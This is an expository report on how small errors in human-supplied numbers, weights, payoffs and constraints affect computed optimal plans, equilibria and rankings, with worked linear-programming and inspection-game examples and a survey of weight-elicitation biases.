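# Testing computed optimal solutions and equilibria against small errors in human-specified inputs

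## What the computer solves and what people supply

Mathematical optimization is the search, usually by computer, for the best choice among many, once somebody has specified what counts as best and which choices are open. Game theory covers cases where several people choose and each person's result depends on what the others do. Planners use these tools to divide budgets, schedule staff, compare bids, time inspections and train robots. The computer does the calculations, and it is mostly dependable. People supply the numbers and rules by measuring some, estimating others and guessing the rest, so a correct calculation can still give a wrong answer about the world if an input is wrong.

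In this report, the *formulation* is the decision written out as variables, an objective and constraints for a plan, or as players, moves and payoffs for a game. An *input error* is the difference between a number or rule that a person supplied and the true one. The *nominal solution* is the answer the computer returns when it treats every input as exact. A *perturbation* is a change to one or more inputs, whether deliberate, as in a test, or accidental.

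*TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to repair faulty optimization models, treats a formulation as a mapping that turns the day's demands, capacities and availabilities into a complete problem to solve. Separating the formulation from the data is useful because a wrong formulation can spoil every day's answer, while a wrong demand figure spoils only one day's.

### Four kinds of problem

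The most familiar kind of computed answer is an optimal plan. A person lists the activities, states what a unit of each is worth and what it uses up, and sets the limits. The computer finds how much of each activity to do to get the most value within those limits.

In a weighted ranking, the computer multiplies each option's score on each criterion by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the highest total first. People choose the criteria, the weights and often the scores. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) goes through these choices for car journeys. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saying "minimize time", which trip duration measures directly. Nobody can measure collisions on a trip that had none, so peak acceleration serves as a proxy, and choosing that proxy is already a judgement. The weights then set how many dollars a saved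 minute is worth. Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, so doubling every weight leaves the order of the journeys unchanged.

For a game, the computer finds an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. People supply the list of players, the moves open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of moves. These payoffs include the opponent's, so part of the input is one party's guess about what another party wants.

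The last kind is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. In reinforcement learning, the computer finds one by trial, adjusting the rule to collect more of a numerical reward that a person has defined. In a textbook example, a robot earns 1 for each empty can it picks up and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Someone had to decide that a rescue is as bad as three missed cans, because no instrument can measure that. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), most reward functions that people or language models write as code are weighted sums like this one, and even experts reach them by laborious trial and error. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites earlier work in which people struggled to tune as few as four reward weights, in a task small enough to write out as a table.

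### A linear program in full

Many optimal plans come from solving a *linear program*, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Suppose an agency has 100 staff-hours and 150 budget units for two programs, and gives x hours to the first and y hours to the second. Each hour in the first program brings a benefit of 1.01 and costs 2 budget units. Each hour in the second brings a benefit of 1 and costs 1 budget unit.

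| Line of the linear program | What a person had to supply |
|---|---|
| maximize 1.01x + y | the benefit of an hour in each program |
| x + y ≤ 100 | the number of staff-hours |
| 2x + y ≤ 150 | the budget, and the cost of an hour in each program |
| x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 | only the remark that hours cannot be negative |

A plan is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint. On a graph with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the staff limit is a line from (0, 100) to (100, 0), and the budget limit is a steeper line from (0, 150) to (75, 0). They cross at (50, 50). The feasible plans fill the four-sided area below both lines, with corners at (0, 0), (75, 0), (50, 50) and (0, 100).

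All plans with the same total benefit lie on a straight line that falls by 1.01 for each step to the right, and a higher total gives a parallel line further out. The best plan is where this line last touches the figure as it moves outward. Here that is the corner (50, 50), because the line's slope of 1.01 lies between the slope of the staff limit, which is 1, and that of the budget limit, which is 2. If the line had been parallel to an edge there, every plan on that edge would have tied for best, including the corners at its ends. So at least one corner is always optimal, even when other points do equally well.

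Arithmetic gives the same result. The plan (25, 75) is halfway between (0, 100) and (50, 50), and its benefit, 100.25, is halfway between theirs. Every feasible plan is a weighted average of corners, and its benefit is the same weighted average of their benefits, so it cannot exceed the benefit of the best corner. The simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programs, relies on this and moves from corner to corner. In the staff-hours program the corners are worth 0, 75.75, 100.5 and 100, so the nominal solution is (50, 50), worth 100.5.

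### A game in full

An inspector decides whether to audit a firm, and the firm decides whether to cheat. An audit costs the inspector 1. Undetected cheating earns the firm 1 and does damage that the inspector's agency values at 4. If the inspector catches the firm cheating, the firm loses 4 and the damage is undone. In each cell below, the inspector's payoff comes first and the firm's second.

| | Firm complies | Firm cheats |
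|---|---|---|
| **Inspector audits** | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| **Inspector does not audit** | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest checking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same time. No cell of this table passes that check. If the firm complies, the inspector would rather save the cost of the audit. If the inspector never audits, the firm would rather cheat. But if the firm cheats, the inspector would rather audit, and if the inspector audits, the firm would rather comply.

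The solution is a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among actions with stated probabilities. If the inspector audits one time in five, cheating brings the firm −4 with probability 1/5 and 1 with probability 4/5. That averages to 0, the same as complying. If the firm cheats one time in four, the inspector loses an average of 1 (a quarter of 4) by skipping the audit, the same as by auditing. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so these two probabilities form a Nash equilibrium.

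Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players can choose among their moves at random. A game can have several equilibria. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but in other games it can differ. A solver that returns only one equilibrium in those other games may be selecting among outcomes that the players might value quite differently.

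Computed strategies seldom form an exact equilibrium, so a looser definition is useful. An *ε-equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Suppose the inspector audits 16 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, while the firm still cheats one time in four. Cheating is now worth 0.20 on average. The firm earns a quarter of that, 0.05, but would earn the full 0.20 by always cheating, so it could gain 0.15. The inspector can't gain by deviating. The pair is therefore a 0.15-equilibrium, and whether 0.15 is small depends on what one unit of payoff represents.

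### Three kinds of error

The simplest error is a wrong number. The AMPL textbook chapter *Accounting for Uncertainty* mentions a warehouse whose records misstate the stock and a chemical whose concentration differs from the expected one. It also lists errors in execution, such as a device that delivers slightly less of an ingredient than planned. Sometimes no single true number exists. One of the first linear programs, which George Dantzig used to test the simplex algorithm, looked for the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. Decades later, Dantzig was still wondering what to enter for an apple. *Robust Optimization of Large-Scale Systems* (Mulvey, Vanderbei and Zenios, 1995) quotes him pointing out that the vitamin C in 100 grams of apple ranges from 2.0 to 20.8 units, depending on the variety.

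A missing or wrong part of the formulation is harder to notice, since every number in it may be right. Bouscary and colleagues give a toy example in which a manufacturer chooses how many motors, x, and machines, y, to make. The formulation maximizes 2x + 5y subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4, in whole numbers. The computer returns (0, 3), which is three machines and no motors. But each machine needs a motor, and the formulation omits the constraint x ≥ y. With that constraint added, the best plan is (2, 2), which is worth 14, compared with 15 for the impossible plan.

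The same example shows why people misdiagnose such failures. A production manager who sees the plan (0, 3) will probably change it to (2, 2) without saying which rule was missing. An analyst who sees only the correction could explain it by cutting the value of a machine from 5 to 2.5, which also makes (2, 2) the best plan. The repaired model would match the manager's choice, but with a wrong value and the rule still missing, it might well give a bad plan for the next order.

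Games have gaps of this kind too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if both cooperated. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, but Holt and Roth report that people in experiments consistently cooperate to some extent. They add that people in bargaining experiments often care about fairness as much as about their own winnings. In that case, a payoff table that records only the money is incomplete, even if the sums are accurate.

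In a faulty translation, the verbal description is right but the mathematics doesn't match it. For example, a careless modeller could turn "two programs share 100 staff-hours" into x ≤ 100 and y ≤ 100, which gives each program its own 100 hours. Every number is still correct, but the computer now returns (25, 100), with a benefit of 125.25. This plan needs 125 staff-hours, and the agency has only 100. The error increased the reported benefit. Dropping or loosening a constraint can never lower the best value a solver finds, so an unexpectedly good result is a reason to reread the constraints.

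*OptArgus* (2026) catalogues dozens of slips like this, including minimizing where the text calls for maximizing, turning a firm limit into a penalty or a preference into a firm limit, entering a number in the wrong unit, and leaving out a capacity. Language models that write formulations also make such slips. *SemOPT* (2026) sorted the 40 errors left by one such system and found 28 in the mathematical model, with constraints the largest source. Comparing the mathematics with the text will expose a bad translation, such as the separate allowances, but not an incomplete description, such as a text that never mentioned that machines need motors.

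### Three kinds of effect

An input error can change the computed plan, make it worse, or make it infeasible. Each effect requires a different comparison, though people tend to confuse them. The plan has changed if it differs from the one the computer would have returned from the true inputs. It is worse if it is worth less than that plan when both are judged by the true inputs. The difference in worth is the *loss*, which many authors call regret. The plan is infeasible if it violates the true constraints.

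A small change in an input can greatly change the optimal plan, yet the old plan may still earn almost as much as the new one. *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* (Higle and Wallace, 2003) describes a furniture company that can sell up to 150 desks, 125 tables and 300 chairs. A chair costs $10.60 to make and sells for $10, so the optimal plan includes no chairs and earns a profit of $4,165. If the price of a chair rises to $11, the optimal plan includes 300 chairs. But each chair would earn only 40 cents, so a company that kept to the old plan would give up $120, a little under 3 percent of the best possible profit.

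This happens because a solver returns the best plan even when another is almost as good. As the benefits change, the best achievable value changes gradually, but the best plan stays the same for a while and then jumps to another corner. In the staff-hours problem, the corner (0, 100), which shuts the first program completely, is worth only half a percent less than the optimum, so a small change in the benefits can change the plan greatly with very little effect on its value.

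A solution can be stable even when the formulation leaves out something important. In the furniture example, the advice "make all the desks and tables that will sell, and no chairs" holds for every level of demand, so a standard sensitivity report would look reassuring. Suppose, though, that the company has to build before it learns the demand. It makes 150 desks and 125 tables at a cost of $9,835, then sells only 50 desks and 20 tables for $3,800. It loses $6,035, whereas a plan made for that demand would have earned $1,124, a difference of $7,159. The formulation left out when the company learns the demand, and no change to its numbers would have revealed the omission.

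Infeasibility needs separate treatment because the usual measure of loss doesn't work for a plan that can't be carried out. The plan (25, 100) has a calculated benefit of 125.25, but the agency can't obtain that benefit without enough staff. Someone first has to specify how much harm a shortfall does, or what the agency would do about it. Mulvey and colleagues also separate the two issues, calling a solution "solution robust" if it stays close to optimal as the data vary and "model robust" if it stays almost feasible. In their version of the diet problem, the uncertain figure is the calcium in a dollar's worth of navy beans, estimated at 11.4 units but possibly anywhere from 9.5 to 12.5. The shopping list and its cost stay the same, but in 10 of the 13 cases they tried, the calcium it supplies misses the target by more than 0.02 units. Some people may need to buy supplements as a result,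 though the difference may not matter for a healthy person.

Bouscary and colleagues found both failures when they tested their automatically repaired formulations on cases not used in the repair. With the strongest language model they tried, 88 percent of the answers were feasible under the true formulation, and 76 percent were both feasible and within 1 percent of the best value. About 12 percent of the answers therefore broke a real constraint, and another 12 percent broke none but missed the best value by more than 1 percent.

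For a ranking, the loss is the difference in true score between the option ranked first and the option that should have been. For a policy, it is the difference in true reward between the chosen policy and the best one. The loss is harder to measure in a game because the other player may respond to the error. An inspector who audits 16 percent of the time instead of 20 percent still has an expected payoff of −1 if the firm keeps cheating one time in four. If the firm notices and cheats every time, the inspector's expected payoff falls to −3.52.

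## Estimating how wrong the supplied numbers may be

To test a computed answer by changing its inputs, an analyst has to decide how far to change them. Almost any ranking will pass if each weight moves by only 1 percent, and almost none will if each weight can take any value. The plausible size of an error depends on how people arrived at the number, a relationship researchers have studied closely for weights.

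In the usual weighted ranking, each criterion is scored from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. Its weight is the value of going from worst to best on that criterion, compared with doing so on the others. A weight therefore has no definite meaning until one knows the range between those two levels. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of someone whose most important goal in a new job is salary, but who still wouldn't take an otherwise worse job for 10 Finnish marks more.

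### How people state weights and estimates

Suppose a tenant is comparing flats on three criteria from an experiment in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026). Rent ranges from 600 to 1,500 euros a month, commuting distance from 5 to 15 kilometres, and distance to the shops from 100 to 500 metres.

The quickest method is direct rating. The tenant rates the importance of each criterion, typically from 0 to 10, and the analyst divides each rating by the total. In point allocation, which Bottomley and Doyle (2013) compare with direct rating, the tenant divides 100 points among the criteria instead. The tenant can use either method without thinking about the ranges.

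Swing weighting accounts for the range of each criterion. The tenant imagines a flat that is worst on every criterion, at 1,500 euros, 15 kilometres and 500 metres, and chooses which one to improve to its best level first. That improvement gets 100 points, and the tenant gives each of the others fewer. The analyst again divides each score by the total. SMART, the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, starts by giving 10 points to the least important criterion, then gives more to the rest.

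To answer a trade-off question, the tenant compares two imaginary flats that both start at the worst level on every criterion. One flat then gets the 5-kilometre commute, and the tenant lowers the rent of the other until the two are equally attractive. If that happens at 1,140 euros, a rent cut of 360 euros, out of a possible 900, is worth as much as the whole improvement in the commute. If every euro counts the same, the commute's weight is 360/900, or 0.4, of the rent's. One such answer for each criterion other than rent, plus the rule that weights sum to 1, determines all the weights.

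In pairwise comparison, best known from the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), the tenant says which of two criteria matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). With n criteria there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but n − 1 ratios would be enough to set the weights, so with three or more criteria the answers can contradict each other. Someone who rates A at 2 times B and B at 3 times C should rate A at 6 times C, but might say 4. The computer finds compromise weights from the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. The table's largest eigenvalue, λ, equals n if the ratios agree perfectly and exceeds n otherwise. *Stakeholder priorities for sustaining operations and maintenance of school sanitation facilities* defines the consistency index as (λ − n)/(n − 1). For the answers 2, 3 and 4, λ is 3.018 and the index is 0.009.

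Costs, demands and probabilities often come from experts. An analyst can ask them for a low value, a high value and a best guess, and should do so before mentioning any figure, because estimates stay close to a number people have just seen. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment by McElroy and Dowd in which people guessed the length of the Mississippi, which is about 2,300 miles. Those who first saw "more than 200 miles" guessed about 700 on average, and those who first saw "less than 20,000 miles" guessed about 10,000. Experts may also have a stake in the outcome, as Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) note in *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*.

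### Errors in stated weights

If the range of a criterion shrinks, its weight should shrink in proportion. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjust the weight too little. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) tested three weighting methods in two experiments and found direct ratings insensitive to the range. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) lists the results of both papers on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. Von Nitzsch and Weber's average was 0.34. Fischer's figures were 0.12 for direct rating, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs.

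Monat considers a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7, although the three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Adjusting fully for this narrow price range would cut the weight to 0.18. With an index of 0.62, the weight falls only to 0.51, which still ranks the cheapest car first even though it is no better than the others in any other respect. Monat suggests letting people keep their general sense of how much price matters and scoring the cars on a wide, fixed price scale instead. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights for the ranges the researchers set.

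Splitting a criterion into parts can also change its total weight. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) studied this with criteria for a future job. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) lists the participants as 256 graduate students at a business school in Aachen. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviewed the 1988 study and four other splitting experiments. In all five, split and unsplit criteria received different weights. A criterion usually gains weight when the analyst presents it in more detail.

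Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that such conclusions relied on averages over large groups. Averages tend toward equal weights, and with equal weights, any criterion gains total weight when it is split in two. Their later study of individuals, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), found that splitting a criterion could either raise or lower its weight. An analyst therefore cannot correct one person's weights by subtracting a standard amount.

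One cause may be that people use numbers mainly to express an order. A tenant who gives 100 points to rent and 80 to location gives location 44 percent of the weight. If the analyst splits location into commute and shops, and the tenant gives 100 points to rent, 80 to commute and 50 to shops, location's share rises to 57 percent. Marttunen and colleagues also examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions, where weights again seemed to depend on how many sub-criteria each branch had. Warnings don't reliably prevent the bias. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) is one of two studies they cite in which the bias appeared even after participants were told to avoid it.

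The choice of weighting method also affects the weights people give. For *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) recruited 407 people, mostly students, over the internet. Each participant named three jobs and two to five criteria of their own, then weighted the criteria by five methods in random order. The table gives the average ratio between the weights of the two most important criteria, and the weights that ratio would imply if there were only two criteria. The ratios varied a little between groups of participants.

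| Method | Average ratio, first to second | Share of the first, if there were only two |
|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 1.23–1.45 | 55–59% |
| Direct rating | 1.31–1.62 | 57–62% |
| Trade-offs | 1.36–1.56 | 58–61% |
| SMART | 1.46–1.83 | 59–65% |
| Pairwise, with a compressed number scale | 2.17–2.44 | 68–71% |
| Pairwise, with the 1-to-9 scale | 3.76–3.93 | 79–80% |

Much of this difference comes from the numbers each method offers. In swing weighting, 62 percent of participants used only multiples of ten. In pairwise comparison, participants chose phrases such as "strongly more important" about equally often whether the phrase stood for a ratio of 5 or of 2.33. The disagreement affected the final choice less, since all the methods ranked the same job first for 69 percent of participants.

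Even two versions of one method can disagree. Sun and colleagues had 336 people weight the flat criteria using trade-offs in two directions. When people adjusted the most important criterion to match each of the others, the average weights, from most to least important, were 0.592, 0.272 and 0.135. When they adjusted the other criteria to match the least important one, the weights were 0.553, 0.331 and 0.116. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring, in which people start from the worst level of whatever they are adjusting and stop too soon. For one participant, the middle weight differed by 0.66 between the two versions. The versions shared one of their two questions, so fully separate questions might have produced wider gaps.

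A person's answers can also change when the same questions are asked again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that most surveys of preferences about AI ask each question only once, so their designers can't know whether people would repeat their answers. Moolla, Schneider and Marten (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, gave 220 Germans the same survey twice, about two weeks apart, using swing weighting to measure how much they valued nine aspects of health, such as pain and loneliness. Only 42 percent ranked the same aspect first both times, and for five of the nine aspects the agreement between people's two weights was poor. Carelessness probably explains part of this, as 24 participants also reported a different level of education the second time. The group's average values hardly changed, so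 a stable average doesn't show that any one person's weights are reliable.

A simpler task gave better results. In *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*, Bottomley and Doyle (2001) had people weight criteria twice, then applied both sets of weights to simulated options. The same option ranked first under both sets 91 percent of the time when people gave the most important criterion 100 points and worked down, 87 percent when they rated each criterion freely, and 75 percent when they gave the least important criterion 10 points and worked up.

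### Another player's payoffs

All these people were stating their own preferences, whereas an inspector has to fill in a firm's payoffs and can't expect the firm to answer trade-off questions honestly. The firm may care about its reputation, or about a manager's bonus, in ways an outsider can't see. The experiments above didn't measure how much experts disagree about such payoffs. An inspector can estimate this by separately asking several people who know the industry and keeping the lowest and highest answers instead of averaging them.

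Past behaviour can narrow the range of plausible values for a payoff. In the inspection game, the firm gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses L if it is detected. With audits at a rate a, the firm gains on average from cheating if (1 − a) is greater than aL, or L is less than (1 − a)/a. Suppose the firm cheated when the inspector audited 10 percent of the time and stopped when the rate rose to 30 percent. Then L lies between 2.3 and 9, which includes the 4 in the payoff table. This estimate is valid only if the firm knew the audit rate and nothing else changed. It also gives only the ratio of the penalty to the gain.

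### Setting an interval for each input

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one method and asking more questions than the calculation needs. Their advice leads to a procedure for weights:

1. Elicit the weights by two different methods, a week or two apart, without showing the first answers at the second session.
2. Include at least one redundant question, and compare its answer with the one that the other answers imply.
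3. Calculate every set of weights that the answers allow, and note the lowest and highest value of each weight.
4. Widen each range.

The consistency check comes before the calculation because some answers result from misunderstandings. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, 35 of 373 people gave trade-off answers that implied a weight of zero, for example by treating the best salary with the worst career prospects as no better than the worst of both. An analyst should ask the person about such an answer rather than widen the interval to include it.

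The range between two answers needs widening because it rarely covers the plausible values. If a person answers three times and the answers scatter at random around the same value, each is equally likely to be the middle one, so the third falls between the first two only one time in three. If the scatter follows a normal curve, doubling the width of the range raises that chance to 55 percent, and tripling it raises it to 67 percent. People are also overconfident when they give ranges, a bias that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call difficult to correct. Tripling the range is a reasonable rule of thumb for two answers.

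At the first session, the tenant uses swing weighting and gives 100 points to rent, 60 to the commute and 20 to the shops. At the second, the tenant says that the full improvement in the commute is worth 360 euros of rent and the full improvement in the distance to the shops 135 euros. These answers make the commute's weight 0.4 times the rent's weight and the shops' weight 0.15 times. They also imply that the improvement in the shops is worth 3.75 kilometres of commuting, but when the analyst asks, the tenant says 5. Any two of the three trade-off answers are enough to calculate a set of weights.

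| Answers used | Rent | Commute | Shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing points | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Rent–commute and rent–shops | 0.645 | 0.258 | 0.097 |
| Rent–commute and commute–shops | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Rent–shops and commute–shops | 0.690 | 0.207 | 0.103 |
| **Range** | 0.56–0.69 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.10–0.13 |
| **Range, three times as wide** | 0.42–0.82 | 0.08–0.46 | 0.07–0.15 |

The three trade-off answers have a consistency index of only 0.005, which is good, yet the commute's weight varies from 0.21 to 0.26 depending on which two answers the analyst uses. A good index therefore does not replace calculating the range. The last three rows of weights also share answers from a single session, so the four sets count as little more than two independent ones. The example uses the full tripling for this reason.

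The interval for the shops is narrow, which could be luck, so it helps to check it against rounding. If the tenant thinks in tens, 20 points could stand for anything from 15 to 25, which would put the weight between 0.09 and 0.14. The widened interval covers that range. If it didn't, the analyst should extend it.

Any test that uses these intervals has to keep the weights summing to 1, so rent can't be at 0.82 while the commute is at 0.46. The intervals allow the commute to outweigh rent slightly, although the tenant put rent first both times. If the tenant is sure of that order, the analyst can add it as a constraint. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of an invasive species, extends this approach. Its experts answer comparisons with ranges, which become linear inequalities that together define the set of possible weights. For example,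 if the tenant said the commute was worth between 0.3 and 0.6 of the rent, that range would give two inequalities.

For a cost or a demand, two experts or two data sources can replace the two methods. A record of past estimates and actual outcomes is better, because it measures the error directly.

### What the intervals miss

Two methods can be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement does little to show that they are right. The model in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) assumes that people start from equal weights and adjust too little, which leaves the weights too close together. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Rezaei in which the true weights were known. SMART and swing weighting both gave too much weight to minor criteria and too little to major ones, although SMART starts from the least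 important criterion and swing weighting from the most important. However, Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence of a pull toward equal weights in their 61 real cases. An analyst who suspects such a pull should extend the intervals further toward unequal weights, which for the tenant means a higher limit for rent.

Both of the tenant's sessions also used the same three criteria, so any effect of splitting location into commute and shops would be present in both sets of answers. Repeating one method with commute and shops merged would reveal that effect. Repetition doesn't help with a criterion that nobody named, because its weight is zero under every method and its interval has no width.

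## Testing an optimal plan against errors in its objective

An analyst who has an interval for each input can test a plan by moving an input within its interval, solving again and comparing the two plans. The objective, which contains the benefits, prices or costs that determine which plan is best, is a good place to begin. Derval, Ernst and colleagues note in *Sensitivity analysis for linear changes of the constraint matrix* that a plan stays feasible when only the objective changes, since the constraints are the same. The agency can therefore still carry out a plan chosen using the wrong objective, and the test should measure how much value that plan loses compared with the best one.

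### Why the plan jumps

The staff-hours plan of (50, 50) assumes that an hour in the first program has a benefit of 1.01. If the agency had estimated 0.99 instead, the corners would be worth 0, 74.25, 99.5 and 100, and the computer would return (0, 100), which closes the first program. If the true figure was 1.01, this 2 percent error in one number would move half the staff-hours to the second program and reduce the total benefit from 100.5 to 100.

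The plan switches when c, the benefit of an hour in the first program, is exactly 1. The lines of equal benefit have slope c, and the corner (50, 50) is best as long as c lies between 1, the slope of the staff limit, and 2, the slope of the budget limit. This interval, in which c can change alone without changing the plan, is its *sensitivity range*. If the second program's benefit, d, changes instead, the slope is 1.01/d, which lies between 1 and 2 when d is between 0.505 and 1.01. The current value of d is 1, very close to the upper end.

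| Benefit of an hour in the first program | Best plan | Best total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (0, 100) | 100 |
| 1 to 2 | (50, 50) | 50 + 50c |
| above 2 | (75, 0) | 75c |

The formulas agree when c is 1 and when c is 2, so the best total doesn't jump at those values even though the plan does. In each formula, c is multiplied by the number of hours the plan gives to the first program. If a plan includes little of an activity, a small error in that activity's benefit hardly changes the total.

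A large error can also be harmless. If the true benefit is 1.95 and the agency enters 1.05, the computer still returns the right plan. In *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) study programs whose costs come from a machine-learning model and point out that the loss is zero whenever the predicted and true costs have the same optimal corner, however far apart they are. Once the estimate crosses a switching point, the loss depends on how far the true value is from that point. With an estimate of 0.99, the loss is 50(c − 1) for any true benefit c between 1 and 2, which gives 0.5 at 1.01 but 25 at 1.5.

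Zhang and colleagues also measure how close a program is to switching. Adapted to the two benefits here, the measure is the value lost by moving along an edge to a neighbouring corner, divided by the edge's length. Moving from (50, 50) to (0, 100) loses 0.5 over a length of 70.7, which gives 0.007. Moving to (75, 0) loses 24.75 over a length of 55.9, which gives 0.44. By this measure, the agency is about sixty times closer to closing the first program than to closing the second.

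### A bound on the loss

The loss was small in the first example because the error was small, and this holds for any problem with correct constraints. Let f(x) be the true value of a plan x, and g(x) its value according to the supplied objective. Suppose the two differ by at most ε at every feasible plan. Call the truly best plan x\* and the computer's plan x′. Then

f(x′) ≥ g(x′) − ε ≥ g(x\*) − ε ≥ f(x\*) − 2ε.

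The outer steps apply the error limit to x\* and x′, and the middle step holds because x′ maximizes g. So the loss, f(x\*) − f(x′), is at most 2ε. The proof doesn't assume that the objective is linear or that plans can take fractional values, so it also covers nonlinear objectives and whole-number plans. If the solver stops early, within δ of the maximum of g, the bound becomes 2ε + δ. The section on errors in payoffs explains a similar bound for games.

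No tighter bound holds in general. If option A is truly worth 2ε more than option B, and the analyst undervalues A by ε and overvalues B by ε, the two appear to tie and the computer may pick B. But the bound often exceeds the actual loss. In the staff-hours program, an error of 0.02 an hour over at most 75 hours gives ε = 1.5 and a bound of 3, while the actual loss is 0.5.

We can tighten the bound on the loss because an error that adds the same amount to every plan can't change which plan is best. Only the difference between the largest and smallest errors matters. Here the error ranges from 0, for plans without the first program, to 1.5, so the loss is at most 1.5.

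The condition is hard to meet because it must hold "at every feasible plan". An agency that has only run the first program at 50 hours may know the program's benefit well at that level but have little idea what it would be at 75 hours, and the solver still compares the two levels.

### Problems where the plan drifts

The optimal plan can jump only when the edges are straight and the benefit per hour is constant. Suppose instead that each extra hour in a program brings 0.01 less benefit than the hour before, and that there is no budget limit. If the agency gives x of its 100 hours to the first program, the next hour there brings 1.01 − x/100, and the next hour in the second program brings 1 − (100 − x)/100, or x/100. These are equal at the best split, x = 50.5. Replacing 1.01 with 0.99 changes the split to 49.5, a move of one hour, compared with fifty for the linear plan.

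The loss is tiny because, at the best split, both programs bring the same benefit per additional hour. As time moves from one program to the other, a gap opens between these benefits and reaches 0.02 after one hour. The gap averages 0.01 over that hour, so the loss is 0.01. Doubling the error doubles both the time moved and the final gap, which quadruples the loss. An error of e in the benefit causes a loss of 25e².

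Smoothness doesn't always help, though. An error of 0.2 would lower the total benefit by 1 in this version. In the linear version, entering 0.81 for 1.01 still lowers it by only 0.5, because the plan has already moved as far as it can. The plan can also change sharply if returns diminish very slowly. If each hour brought only 0.0001 less than the one before, the best plan would put all 100 hours into the first program at a benefit of 1.01, and none at 0.99.

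### Reading a solver's ranges

Solvers usually print a sensitivity range as an allowable decrease and an allowable increase for each coefficient. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) describes a software library for questioning computed plans, using the example of a factory that makes chairs and tables. A chair takes 2 units of labour and 1 of material, and a table takes 1 unit of labour and 2 of material. The factory has 100 units of labour and 80 of material. The best plan is to make 40 chairs and 20 tables, for a profit of 2,200.

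| Product | Profit per unit | Allowable decrease | Allowable increase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 to 60 |
| Table | 30 | 10 | 50 | 20 to 80 |

The plan stays the same when a profit figure changes within a certain range, but the total profit changes. When Fellahi raised the profit on a chair to 55, the total rose by 15 for each of the 40 chairs, to 2,800.

A planner should compare each range with the interval of plausible values for that number. Suppose the profit on a table could be anywhere from 18 to 42. This interval extends below the range, so the planner should solve again at 18. The best plan there is 50 chairs and no tables, which earns 2,000, while the old plan earns 1,960. The planner could tell from the range that the best plan would change, but had to solve again to learn that keeping the old plan would cost only 2 percent of the profit.

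Ties can also make a printed range wrong for the planner's purpose, even when the solver has made no mistake. Jansen, de Jong and colleagues (1997), in *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming*, described the problems that standard software can cause. Koltai and Tatay (2011), in *A practical approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming under degeneracy*, found that most packages give misleading ranges for some programs.

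One kind of tie arises when more constraints meet at a corner than are needed to determine it. In two dimensions, two lines determine a corner, and each such pair corresponds to what solvers call a basis. Suppose the agency also has a vehicle limit, 3x + 2y ≤ 250. This line passes through (50, 50) and rules out nothing, because it is the sum of the staff and budget limits. The solver can now use more than one pair of limits to describe the same corner. If it uses the staff and budget limits, it reports a range of 1 to 2 for the first benefit. If it uses the staff and vehicle limits, it reports 1 to 1.5, because the vehicle line has a slope of 1.5. The plan actually stays optimal up to 2, so a manager who sees the narrower range might prepare to change the plan unnecessarily.

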